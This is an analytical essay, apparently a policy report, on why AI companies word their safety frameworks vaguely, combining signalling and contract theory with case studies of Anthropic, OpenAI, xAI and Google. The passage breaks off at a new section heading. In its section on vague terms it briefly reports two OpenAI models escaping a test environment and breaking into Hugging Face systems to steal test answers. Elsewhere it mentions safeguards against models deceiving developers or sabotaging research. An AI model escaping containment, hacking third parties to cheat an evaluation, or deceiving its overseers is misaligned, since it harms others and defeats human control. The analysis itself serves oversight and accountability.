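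This theory drops two of Lipman's assumptions, common interests and exact understanding, and comes close to what critics of safety frameworks suspect. Suppose a company intends to add safeguards only when 60 percent of novices succeed with its model's help. It could write "60 percent," but that would alarm many readers. If it writes "significantly help" instead, some readers will mistake it for a much stricter company, which might use the same words.

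In the model, the developer with the safe AI system sends the message that is hardest to mistake for any other, so a strict company should want to distinguish itself. If the theory were the whole explanation, the most cautious AI developers would write the clearest thresholds, but the published frameworks don't show this pattern. xAI's limits are among the most exact, yet its limit on dishonesty is far from strict.

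The same reasoning covers part of the sentence about pausing. A company with little intention of pausing could write "would strongly consider" to sound more like one determined to pause, and "strongly" strengthens that impression without obliging the company to do anything more. But the theory is about how clearly a speaker describes itself, and it doesn't explain why a company would want to keep its freedom to act, which a determined company might also want.

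### When the speaker is uncertain

The accounts based on noise depend on a conflict of interest. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, argue that a vague word can be the best choice even for a cooperative speaker, if the speaker is unsure of the facts.

In their example, a speaker wants to report how many people attended an event, in multiples of ten. The speaker assigns a probability of 64 percent to 40, 16 percent each to 30 and 50, and 1 percent each to 10, 20, 60 and 70, and rules out 0 and 80. The narrowest precise statement that covers every possibility is "between 10 and 70." A listener who had no earlier reason to favor any number will then consider all seven equally likely.

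"Around 40" works differently because the listener doesn't know how wide a range the speaker has in mind. It could be exactly 40, or 40 give or take 10, 20, 30 or 40. The number 40 fits all five of these ranges, 30 and 50 fit four, and 20 and 60 fit three. If the listener considers the five ranges equally likely, the probabilities are 20 percent for 40 and 16 percent each for 30 and 50, falling to 4 percent each for 0 and 80. The listener can therefore infer from "around" that the speaker considers values near 40 more likely.

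Égré and Spector measure the distance between the speaker's beliefs and the listener's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence is 0.65 after "around 40" and 0.89 after "between 10 and 70," so the vague statement leaves the listener's beliefs closer to the speaker's.

This comparison depends on how we score mistakes. "Between 30 and 50" would be right 96 percent of the time and would give the listener much more information than the wider range. The measure excludes it because it assigns an infinite penalty to any statement that rules out a number the speaker thinks possible. A speaker who would accept a 4 percent chance of error might prefer the precise statement.

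Adjectives work in a similar way. On Égré and Spector's account, "tall" means taller than some cutoff that the word leaves open, so a taller person is more likely to exceed it. Suppose a reader thinks that a model might raise novices' success rate by 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percentage points, all equally likely, and that the smallest increase that counts as "significantly" helping is equally likely to be any of these numbers. If a developer then reports that the model significantly helps novices, the reader's probabilities for the five increases become 7, 13, 20, 27 and 33 percent. The reader has learned that a large effect is more likely than a small one without knowing the exact cutoff.

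When used as a threshold, the phrase indicates when the developer will act. If a company isn't sure where the cutoff should be, "significantly" correctly suggests that a rise of 50 points will almost certainly count and a rise of 10 points probably won't. An exact figure would falsely imply that the company had decided on a cutoff.

None of this refutes Lipman's theorem, because Égré and Spector define vagueness differently. Lipman treats a word's meaning as only the way people use it, so he calls a language vague when the speaker describes the same observation differently at different times. Égré and Spector's speaker always says "around 40" when it has the same beliefs, so its language is precise in Lipman's sense. They call it vague because "around 40" has a meaning of its own, which does not specify how far from 40 the number can be.

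The two sides agree on the main limitation, which is that a speaker who can state its probabilities without difficulty can do at least as well without the vague word. Reciting a list of probabilities would be absurd in conversation. But an AI developer publishes long frameworks and longer safety reports, and could easily include a table showing how likely it would be to treat each test result as significant. The theory therefore explains why people habitually use such words better than it explains why the words remain in a document that experts and lawyers have revised many times.

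Lipman also discusses a model by Blume and Board that avoids this problem. The speaker has only certain words available, and the listener doesn't know which. Suppose only some companies' lawyers forbid numerical thresholds. A reader who sees "significantly" can't tell whether the company had no figure in mind or had one it couldn't print. The wording is then vague to outsiders even if each company chooses its words by a fixed rule.

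Uncertainty doesn't explain the sentence about pausing as well. "Would strongly consider" might honestly convey that a company thinks it would probably pause in some situations and has no firm view about others. But a company decides whether it pauses, unlike a person guessing the size of a crowd, who has no control over the number. The company could remove much of the uncertainty by committing, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why it leaves the choice open.

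### The cost of writing every case down

The theory of incomplete contracts offers a more direct explanation of discretionary clauses. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) starts from the fact that describing situations and actions takes effort. The parties can save this effort by writing a rigid contract, meaning its obligations don't vary enough with the circumstances, or by leaving discretion, meaning the contract doesn't specify behavior in enough detail.

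*Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2000) uses the example of an airport guard whose supervisor wants a bag searched if and only if it is red. The guard would prefer to do the opposite. The supervisor can write "search the bag if and only if it is red," which requires two descriptions, one of the action and one of the circumstance. "Search the bag" requires only one, and giving no instruction requires none.

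Suppose that nine bags in ten are red, that the right action is worth 1 to the supervisor, and that the supervisor must pay the guard 0.4 for the effort of taking it. Before the cost of writing, which the table subtracts, the full instruction is worth 0.6 and the rigid one is worth 0.54, because the rigid one is right nine times in ten.

| Cost of each description | "Search if and only if red" | "Search" | No instruction |
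|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.06 | 0 |

As writing costs rise, the best contract changes from a complete rule to a rigid rule, and then to discretion. The rigid rule can be best here only because most bags are red. If half were red, it would be worth 0.3 before writing costs, and the supervisor would do better with either the complete rule or no rule.

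Discretion is also more attractive when the task is burdensome for the person doing it. If the guard needed 0.95 for each correct action, the full instruction would be worth only 0.05 before writing costs. At 0.05 per description, it would not be worth writing. Battigalli and Maggi find that the best contract leaves the most burdensome tasks to the agent's discretion.

Anthropic's sentence about pausing fits this account well. It covers situations that the company's specific commitments don't, and nobody could list all of those situations. A pause is also among the most burdensome things a developer could promise, and a rigid rule, such as a pause whenever a model passes a certain test, would often apply in the wrong cases.

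The theory explains why the company would keep its freedom to decide, but not why it would write this sentence. In Battigalli and Maggi's model, a contract leaves a task to someone's discretion by not mentioning it, so discretion requires no writing. Anthropic would have been just as free to pause if it had written nothing. Its choice to write "would strongly consider pausing" suggests that it also wanted to tell readers something about its intentions, and to explain that we have to return to theories of communication.

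A framework also differs from a contract because it has only one author. The supervisor wants to control the guard and gives up control only to save effort. A developer that writes its own rules may value discretion for its own sake, so it could leave a gap even where a complete rule would be easy to write. Outsiders can't tell from the clause whether the developer left the gap to save effort or to keep its discretion.

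One way to distinguish the two would be to follow a framework over time. In Battigalli and Maggi (2008), *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, the parties can start with a simple clause and later replace it with one that depends on circumstances. US natural gas supply contracts have gained such clauses over the years. If writing costs explain the gaps in safety frameworks, developers should fill those gaps as the same situations recur. Anthropic filled one in July 2026, when it specified which kinds of faster progress count as "dramatic acceleration." Its rewrite that February had instead replaced lists of required controls with more general aims.

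Writing costs do not explain the vagueness of a phrase like "significantly help." Battigalli and Maggi assume that the parties and the courts share a language with no unclear words, so their contracts can omit a case but can't describe one vaguely. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, try to explain why even billion-dollar contracts contain phrases such as "best efforts" and "reasonable care." They found that if drafting has any cost, the best contract distinguishes only a limited number of performance levels, however finely the parties could distinguish them. Costs that arise only when someone has to prove a breach do not have this effect.

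As levels get closer together, the benefit of adding another shrinks faster than the effort of drafting it. If two neighboring levels are a distance t apart, the benefit of adding one between them is roughly proportional to t³ and the drafting effort to t². Reducing the distance to a tenth divides the benefit by a thousand but the effort by only a hundred, so at some point another level is not worth adding. Corrao and colleagues also found an upper limit on the number of levels that does not depend on how much is at stake. By this reasoning, OpenAI's use of only two thresholds for catastrophic risks is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But the levels in this theory have sharp edges, like the ranges in Crawford and Sobel's game. The theory explains why a contract would have few categories, and it treats "best efforts" as a wide category.

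Lipman suggests that people who sign a contract may choose vague words because they fear circumstances they can't yet imagine, in which an exact rule could trap them. They write "taking appropriate care" or "with all due speed" in the hope that everyone will recognize what is appropriate when the time comes. This is probably the most natural explanation of "significantly help," since Anthropic can't foresee every way a model might assist a weapon maker. It would also explain the open-ended sentence about pausing. However, Lipman knew of no plausible model of such contracts, and the explanation relies on both parties having a say in what the words turn out to mean, whereas the developer that wrote "significantly" usually decides whether the help was significant.

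## How penalties for broken promises affect wording

A developer runs little risk in using the word "significantly" if it decides for itself what the word means. The risk is greater if someone else can find its statements false and penalize it. California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks since January 2026, so statements in those frameworks are no longer entirely cheap talk.

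### Exaggeration at a price

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's game with a penalty for lying. A developer that claims a safety level of x when its model's true level is t loses k(x − t)², where k sets the severity of the penalty. Doubling the size of a lie therefore quadruples the penalty. The penalty could come from audits that sometimes catch false reports, the work of faking data, or a dislike of lying.

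Suppose the bias b is 0.25, at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and k is also 0.25. A developer whose model is at 0.1 claims 0.48, and one whose model is at 0.2 claims 0.71. The regulator knows how much developers exaggerate and can work out the true values, but the developers still incur the penalty. The developer at 0.1 would do worse by telling the truth, because the regulator would infer that its model was at 0.005.

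The size of the exaggeration follows from a balance. By passing for a slightly safer model, the developer gains 2b for each unit of extra freedom. The bigger lie costs it 2k(x − t) for each unit added to the claim. When these effects cancel, claims rise with true safety at the rate

dx/dt = b / (k(x − t))

Each developer has to claim more safety than developers with less safe models do, but the scale ends at 1. In this example, every developer whose model's safety is above 0.28 claims 1. The regulator can't tell these developers apart and responds to all of them with 0.64. Kartik proves that a more severe penalty shrinks this group but never eliminates it.

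| Penalty k, with a bias of 0.25 | Developers that reveal their model's exact safety | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% |
| 0.05 | Those below 0.06 | 18% |
| 0.25 | Those below 0.28 | 62% |
| 1 | Those below 0.66 | 96% |

Even a modest penalty lets a regulator learn something from a developer it otherwise could not believe at all. A penalty can also change whether the regulator should let the developer make the decision or ask the developer for information and then decide for itself. With a bias of 0.1 and no penalty, the regulator's average squared error is 0.031 if it relies on cheap talk and 0.010 if it lets the developer decide. A penalty of k = 0.25 reduces the error from asking to about 0.0045, which makes asking the better choice.

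When the penalty is very small, nearly all the formal claims look alike. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) shows that the speaker may still convey information through accompanying remarks that carry no penalty. In Kartik's example, a sales agent hands in a demand forecast and adds, "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual." Similarly, two AI developers might both certify that their safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, but readers could learn more about the remaining risk if one of them also spends ten pages on what could still go wrong.

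### Misleading without lying

Kartik also lets the developer claim a range, and assumes there is no penalty if the range contains the truth. A developer at 0.1 can then safely say "between 0.1 and 1". This statement is coarse rather than vague, although Kartik calls it vague. If readers assumed the midpoint, they would believe 0.55, and the developer would have misled them without saying anything false.

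Kartik's regulator treats a range as a claim of its lowest value, so the developer gains nothing by stating a range that starts at 0.1 instead of claiming 0.1 outright. Imprecision helps the developer only if readers are less suspicious than this regulator.

Words with unclear boundaries also protect companies, because claims that use them are hard to prove false. Suppose a company writes that fewer than 30 percent of novices succeeded with its model's help, and the true figure is 40 percent. Anyone with the data can show that the claim is false. The company could instead write that the model does not "significantly" help novices, which would give many readers much the same impression. If only one judge in four would call 40 percent significant, the company's expected penalty falls by three-quarters.

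Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, tested whether people would rather be vague than lie, and whether listeners notice. They had 96 people at Tilburg University play 21 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, a leader and a follower each chose whether to contribute to a joint project worth 0, 0.75 or 1.5, all equally likely. Only the leader knew the value. The leader chose first and, in two of the three versions, sent a message about the value.

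The leader has a reason to hide the middle value, 0.75. Once the leader has contributed, a follower who knows the value is 0.75 will hold back, because that earns the follower 100 points instead of 90. This leaves the leader with 30 points instead of 90. When the value is 1.5, the follower earns 180 points by contributing and 160 by holding back. A follower who thinks the two values are equally likely therefore does better on average by contributing.

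In one version, the leader had to name a single value. In another, the leader could also name several values or send a blank message. The table shows what leaders wrote when the value was 0.75.

| Message when the value was 0.75 | Single values only | Imprecise messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "1.5" (a lie) | 63% | 28% |
| "0.75" (the truth) | 28% | 28% |
| "0" (a lie) | 8% | 4% |
| Several values, or blank | Not available | 40% |

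Imprecise messages replaced lies, while the share of precise, truthful messages stayed the same. This supports the idea that people dislike lying but are willing to hide the truth in other ways.

When the news was good (a value of 1.5), leaders stated the value exactly 78 percent of the time and were imprecise only 19 percent of the time. An imprecise message should therefore have made followers suspicious. For example, when a leader contributed and sent a blank message, the value was 0.75 in 63 percent of cases and 1.5 in the other 37 percent.

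After the leader had contributed, followers contributed 87 percent of the time if the message was "1.5," 79 percent if it was blank and 71 percent if it was "0.75 or 1.5." Serra-Garcia and colleagues found no significant differences among these rates, although with only four independent groups of players in each version, they could have missed a moderate one. More surprisingly, followers also contributed 74 percent of the time when the leader admitted that the value was 0.75, compared with about 33 percent when leaders could send only single values.

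Followers therefore seem to have stopped reading the messages and copied the leader's actions instead, perhaps because there were more possible messages to interpret. Regulators are paid to read more closely, but customers and the public may not. The experiment also differs from AI safety because hiding the middle value made both players better off on average, so leaders may have felt freer to hide it than they would if doing so harmed someone.

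### What the laws punish

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue of at least $500 million, Fortune (2026) reported. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether a company follows its framework. The word "misleading" could cover a true statement that leaves a false impression.

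California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). Before passing the bill, lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California Assembly analysis.

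New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's code of practice puts similar obligations on the companies that sign it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that all three add legal weight to the frameworks but leave the companies to decide and check the substance themselves.

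A rule that punishes a company for breaking its promises, but sets no minimum for what they must contain, encourages the company to word them so that they are hard to break. To see how strong this incentive is, suppose that a developer's resolve r and the burden of its safeguard are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer then keeps its promise with probability r. Suppose also that making an exact promise earns the developer trust worth $1 million, and that breaking it costs $2 million in fines and reputation.

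A developer makes this promise only if r is above 0.5. So far the penalty works as its supporters hoped, since outsiders can expect such promises to hold 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no penalty and every developer made them.

The developer could instead write a vague promise, which earns half as much trust but lets the state prove only one breach in ten. Developers then write the exact promise only if r is above 0.72. The others choose the vague one, including some that would have made the exact promise if it had been the only option. If readers give the vague promise 90 percent as much trust as the exact one, only developers with r above 0.94 write the exact one. The penalty therefore makes exact promises more believable but also rarer, especially if readers are as inattentive to wording as the followers in the Tilburg experiment.

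The fines are small for companies of this size. Gallagher writes that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. A company with that revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Lawsuits and bad publicity could cost much more, and loose wording makes them, like the fines, easier to avoid.

xAI's experience shows the risk of being exact. One week after it published its limit of 50 percent on the honesty test MASK, it released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, which moved the argument from the number to the scope of the promise. This happened before SB 53 took effect, but a lawyer advising another company would probably notice that the number had made the accusation easy.

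Companies can also reduce their exposure to penalties by choosing which document the law applies to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly named its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under California law. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices, some of which go beyond legal requirements.

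This separation has some merit, because companies might delete their ambitious goals if every one carried a fine. But it also means that the more detailed promises may have less legal force. They still have some, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the official framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

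OpenAI had not yet made this division when a dispute arose over one clause of its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the law.

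GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the preset scores on all three of the company's main hacking tests and succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out.

A High rating in cybersecurity calls for several protections. One guards against the risk that a misaligned model could deceive its developers or sabotage their research when the company uses it on a large scale internally. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place.

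OpenAI responded in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed the protection. It said it had meant to require the protection only when a model had this capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so on its reading there was no breach.

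If OpenAI was right that the clause was ambiguous, the reading it preferred still relied on a vague term, long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for such autonomy and used substitutes. A spokesperson said that neither the substitutes nor its experts' assessments had shown it. But the system card stated that the hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy," and that US government testers had seen the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

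The other reading would have caused problems for OpenAI. The company was monitoring its internal use of the model, but not in real time, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

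The strongest point against OpenAI is that it published its interpretation in the safety report for the model that needed it. An ambiguous clause lets the company that wrote it wait until a case arises and then choose the less demanding reading. OpenAI would have had this advantage whether it planned the ambiguity or drafted the clause badly, and the published record is consistent with either. SB 53's good-faith exemption could help the company if a court found its reading reasonable. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

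### Can vague terms become clearer over time?

Defenders of flexible wording can reply that many vague legal standards work. "Reasonable care" has no exact definition, but generations of court decisions have made its application fairly predictable. Courts also often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, ambiguous wording would count against the developer.

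Public argument can narrow a term's meaning even without a court. OpenAI gave its critics a standard to apply to later models when it tied the disputed protection to long-range autonomy. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reportedly operated on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, recalled OpenAI's answer from February and asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had this autonomy.

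The same incident showed that it can be unclear whether a model has met a threshold. Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. But the threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels," and Johnston noted that the attack might not have used the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical.

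A vague word can still clearly apply in some cases. Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance." In February 2026, it released an updated reasoning mode called Deep Think that scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the model Google said Deep Think ran on. Hardly anyone would call that increase immaterial. According to Gallagher, Google first replied that its evaluations of the earlier model applied to Deep Think, then said it had carried out additional ones.

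Still, courts need a steady supply of cases and a text that stays the same long enough to interpret. Developers revise their frameworks within months, so a company may have replaced a clause by the time a judge interprets it. Gallagher also points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release, when the answer would matter most.

General laws against deception may be less sensitive to wording, because they concern the impression a statement leaves. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but California still sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

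Lawmakers could also set minimum content for the frameworks. Gallagher compares the present system to letting a public company write the accounting rules for its own audit, and would prefer standards set by experts under government oversight, as in accounting. Dean Ball, a policy analyst Gallagher cites, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

Some duties avoid this difficulty because anyone can check them without technical judgment. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). It is much easier to check whether a company has published a document than to settle what "in conjunction with" was supposed to mean. A law could similarly require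 developers to publish their interpretation of each threshold before they test a new model. Developers could still choose their own standards, but they could no longer choose between two readings after seeing the results.

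## Strategic vagueness or honest uncertainty

A company that writes its own safety standards has a reason to word them loosely, but it would also do so if it didn't know how to measure danger. Three explanations fit much of the evidence: the company's interests may conflict with its readers', it may fear that outsiders will catch it breaking a promise, or it may not know where the danger begins. Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes to its policy since 2023, so researchers can test these explanations on one company over time.

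### What each explanation predicts

If a conflict of interest explains the vagueness, the developer knows more than it writes. It uses broad terms because readers would not believe more precise ones, or because it doesn't want them to know more. We should then find vague wording wherever readers' reactions matter, in both thresholds and responses. New knowledge would do little to make the wording more precise, because a lack of knowledge did not cause the vagueness. The vaguest developers would be those whose interests differ most from the public's.

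A developer may fear a visible breach even if it has nothing to hide about its models. To prove a breach, critics have to show that a model crossed the threshold and that the developer then failed to respond as promised, so the developer can protect itself by keeping either the threshold or the response vague. Suppose critics have a 20 percent chance of proving that a model crossed a vague threshold, and an independent 90 percent chance of proving that the developer failed to deliver an exact response. Their chance of proving both is 18 percent. If the developer instead makes the threshold exact and the response vague, the two chances are reversed and their product is still 18 percent, so the much clearer threshold has not made a breach easier to prove.

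If developers write vague thresholds because they fear a lawsuit or scandal, their wording should become vaguer as they get closer to having to keep a demanding promise. The vaguest thresholds would come from the developers with the most to lose, whether or not they were careless about safety.

If developers are vague because they are uncertain, their thresholds should be vague for capabilities that nobody can measure well, and their planned responses should be vague only where nobody knows which safeguards would work. They should describe distant capability levels more vaguely than near ones. Their wording should become more exact as testing improves, and the most experienced developers should use the most exact wording.

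| | Conflict of interest | Fear of visible breach | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the wording is vague | Wherever readers' reactions matter | In at least one half of the promise, probably the costlier one | Where tests or safeguards don't yet exist |
| As knowledge grows | Little change | Vaguer if a costly promise is about to fall due | More exact |
| Vaguest developers | Those furthest from the public interest | Those with the most to lose from a proven breach | Those with the least experience of testing |
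| The developer's private criteria | More exact than the public ones | More exact than the public ones | As vague as the public ones |

Anthropic and OpenAI have tested models for dangerous abilities more extensively than most companies, yet xAI published more exact limits. This is some evidence against the idea that thresholds are vague because developers know too little. But experience may teach a company how little a test score proves. Knowing more about the risks can also worsen a conflict of interest. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points out that some developers could credibly say they think the risks are negligible. Anthropic would find that harder to say because it takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, and an honest estimate could be alarming.

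### Three days late

Anthropic's first policy contained several exact rules about testing. The company had to repeat its full set of tests at least every three months, use 1 percent of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, and leave a 6x buffer for further scaling before a model reached a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished its latest tests three days late. In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company had also replaced the tasks that the policy specified for measuring autonomy, which, on one reading of the policy, required changing the text first.

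Anthropic judged that these lapses each created minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed "more flexibility." The revised policy extended the testing interval to six months. It replaced the buffer and the 1 percent rule with general requirements to match a likely attacker's effort and to give "informal estimates" of how further development would affect the results.

Fear of breach would explain this sequence well, because the exact rules had made Anthropic's lapses easy to see and the company then relaxed those rules. But Anthropic published the list of lapses itself, which a company determined to hide them would not have done.

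Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because, it said, the deadline had made its teams rush. Uncertainty about how to test cannot explain the change, because a company can tell when three months have passed without resolving it. Six months is as exact as three, so the change made the rule easier to keep but no vaguer.

Ignorance is a much better explanation for dropping the buffer. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict how large a buffer it needed. The company had learned that it knew less than it had thought, and the vaguer wording accurately reflected that. But if a company can attribute both sharper and vaguer wording to learning, no revision could count against this explanation. It is more convincing when the company can say what it tried to measure and why it failed, as Anthropic could with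 the buffer.

Anthropic's original policy promised that the company would "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" in training if one became necessary. Collman and colleagues noticed that the March 2025 version no longer contained this promise, and the changelog doesn't list its removal. Failure to measure a model's danger doesn't explain this change, because a company can set money aside without measuring the danger. Anthropic may have thought the promise redundant, but weaker resolve or fear of breaking it would explain its removal more easily than ignorance would.

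In May 2025, Anthropic next revised the security part of ASL-3, its name for a stronger set of safeguards. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers this security had to stop. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It argued that the main danger was many people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the model's safeguards than through theft by a few employees. This may well be right, but Anthropic weakened the requirement in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect, as we would expect if it feared breaching its own policy.

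### The "zone of ambiguity"

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble applying its own thresholds. On February 10 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of this strength.

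Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its announcement gave three reasons, the first of which was a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the models were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

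The other reasons were political and practical. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but American policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. The higher levels of Anthropic's own policy also called for protections that one company might be unable to build alone. For example, the research organization RAND had written that its highest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible." Anthropic therefore kept its demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry and stopped committing to meet them unilaterally.

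The difficulty of measuring capabilities explains the zone of ambiguity, but not why Anthropic loosened its response. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can still take precautions, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it applied ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether its model needed them. The company writes that it could do this "at reasonable costs" but that higher levels might be different, and it weakened its commitment where the costs of caution were too high.

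The revision history also contains evidence of honest ignorance. In 2023 Anthropic described the nearer levels of safeguards in detail and intentionally left the more distant ones largely undefined, as we would expect if the vagueness came from ignorance. In 2026 it considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. It instead announced that it would no longer make the promise, and many people criticized it. A company that cared only about avoiding a visible breach might have kept the impressive labels and quietly weakened what they required.

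### The case for loose commitments

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people who wrote it predicted the future correctly, but otherwise gets in the way of doing the right thing. A bad rule can also take safety staff away from more useful work. People who find a rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its spirit, and may come to resent safety measures in general. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but thinks supporters of rigid ones overlook these drawbacks.

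Karnofsky's argument against promising a pause depends on what he calls the "grey zone," the period when a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet persuade anyone that it is dangerous. This period can be long. Anthropic entered it for biological weapons in May 2025, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone at that point would look "deluded and over-alarmist," and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but has "very low confidence" that he could define them in advance.

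He gives similar reasons for the loose wording of Anthropic's commitments about competitors. The company rarely knows what safeguards its competitors have, so an exact rule could force a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He would rather companies competed on the quality of the safety reports they publish than on the text of their policies.

Karnofsky also considers how regulators might read the change. They might conclude that companies recommend standards they don't intend to meet, and that "this is just cheap talk." Or they might conclude that companies cannot keep risks low without regulation. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true, and sees little value in a policy that conceals them.

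### The case against them

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic objects strongly to how Anthropic had presented the older policy. The critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The critic had also repeatedly warned that a company developing AI at full speed could not protect its models from state-backed hackers, and says employees dismissed the warning. According to the critic, some people then planned on the assumption that China would be unable to steal the most powerful models.

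Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the older policy had stated clearly when the company would pause, and that the company had since changed it. The critic answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. A website could promise never to share its users' private messages, then change its privacy policy and share them. Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise its policy so easily, saying that he began pushing for this rewrite a year before it appeared. He also points out that the older policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The critic thinks that if the promise depended on other companies, the policy should have said so directly.

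Part of Karnofsky's account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is evidence against honest uncertainty. When he first promoted these policies with METR, he already thought that developers couldn't protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He still favored setting such goals, to establish that they were desirable, and expected companies to object to anything they couldn't do. So at least one designer of the original idea doubted that developers could keep all their promises. But Karnofsky did not join Anthropic full-time until January 2025, and its leaders may have been more optimistic in 2023.

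Collman and colleagues make the most direct argument that the vagueness comes from a conflict of interest. They think an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether AI companies should exist at all, so the companies are under pressure to avoid making one "in plausibly deniable ways." They do not think it is a coincidence that the frameworks put no numbers on their uncertainty.

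Collman and colleagues also argue that ignorance does not excuse vague thresholds. The less a company knows, the wider its range of estimates should be, but it can still publish the range. Anthropic's 2025 policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough, and Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk may still be large.

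This is a good argument against silence, but it doesn't establish a motive. Collman and colleagues infer the motive from the companies' incentives and omissions, and cite no internal documents that would confirm it. Their critique also predates the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in February 2026. Anthropic said these reports "quantify risk" across its released models, but its policy requires only an overall assessment, which need not be numerical.

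### A sharper threshold with less attached to it

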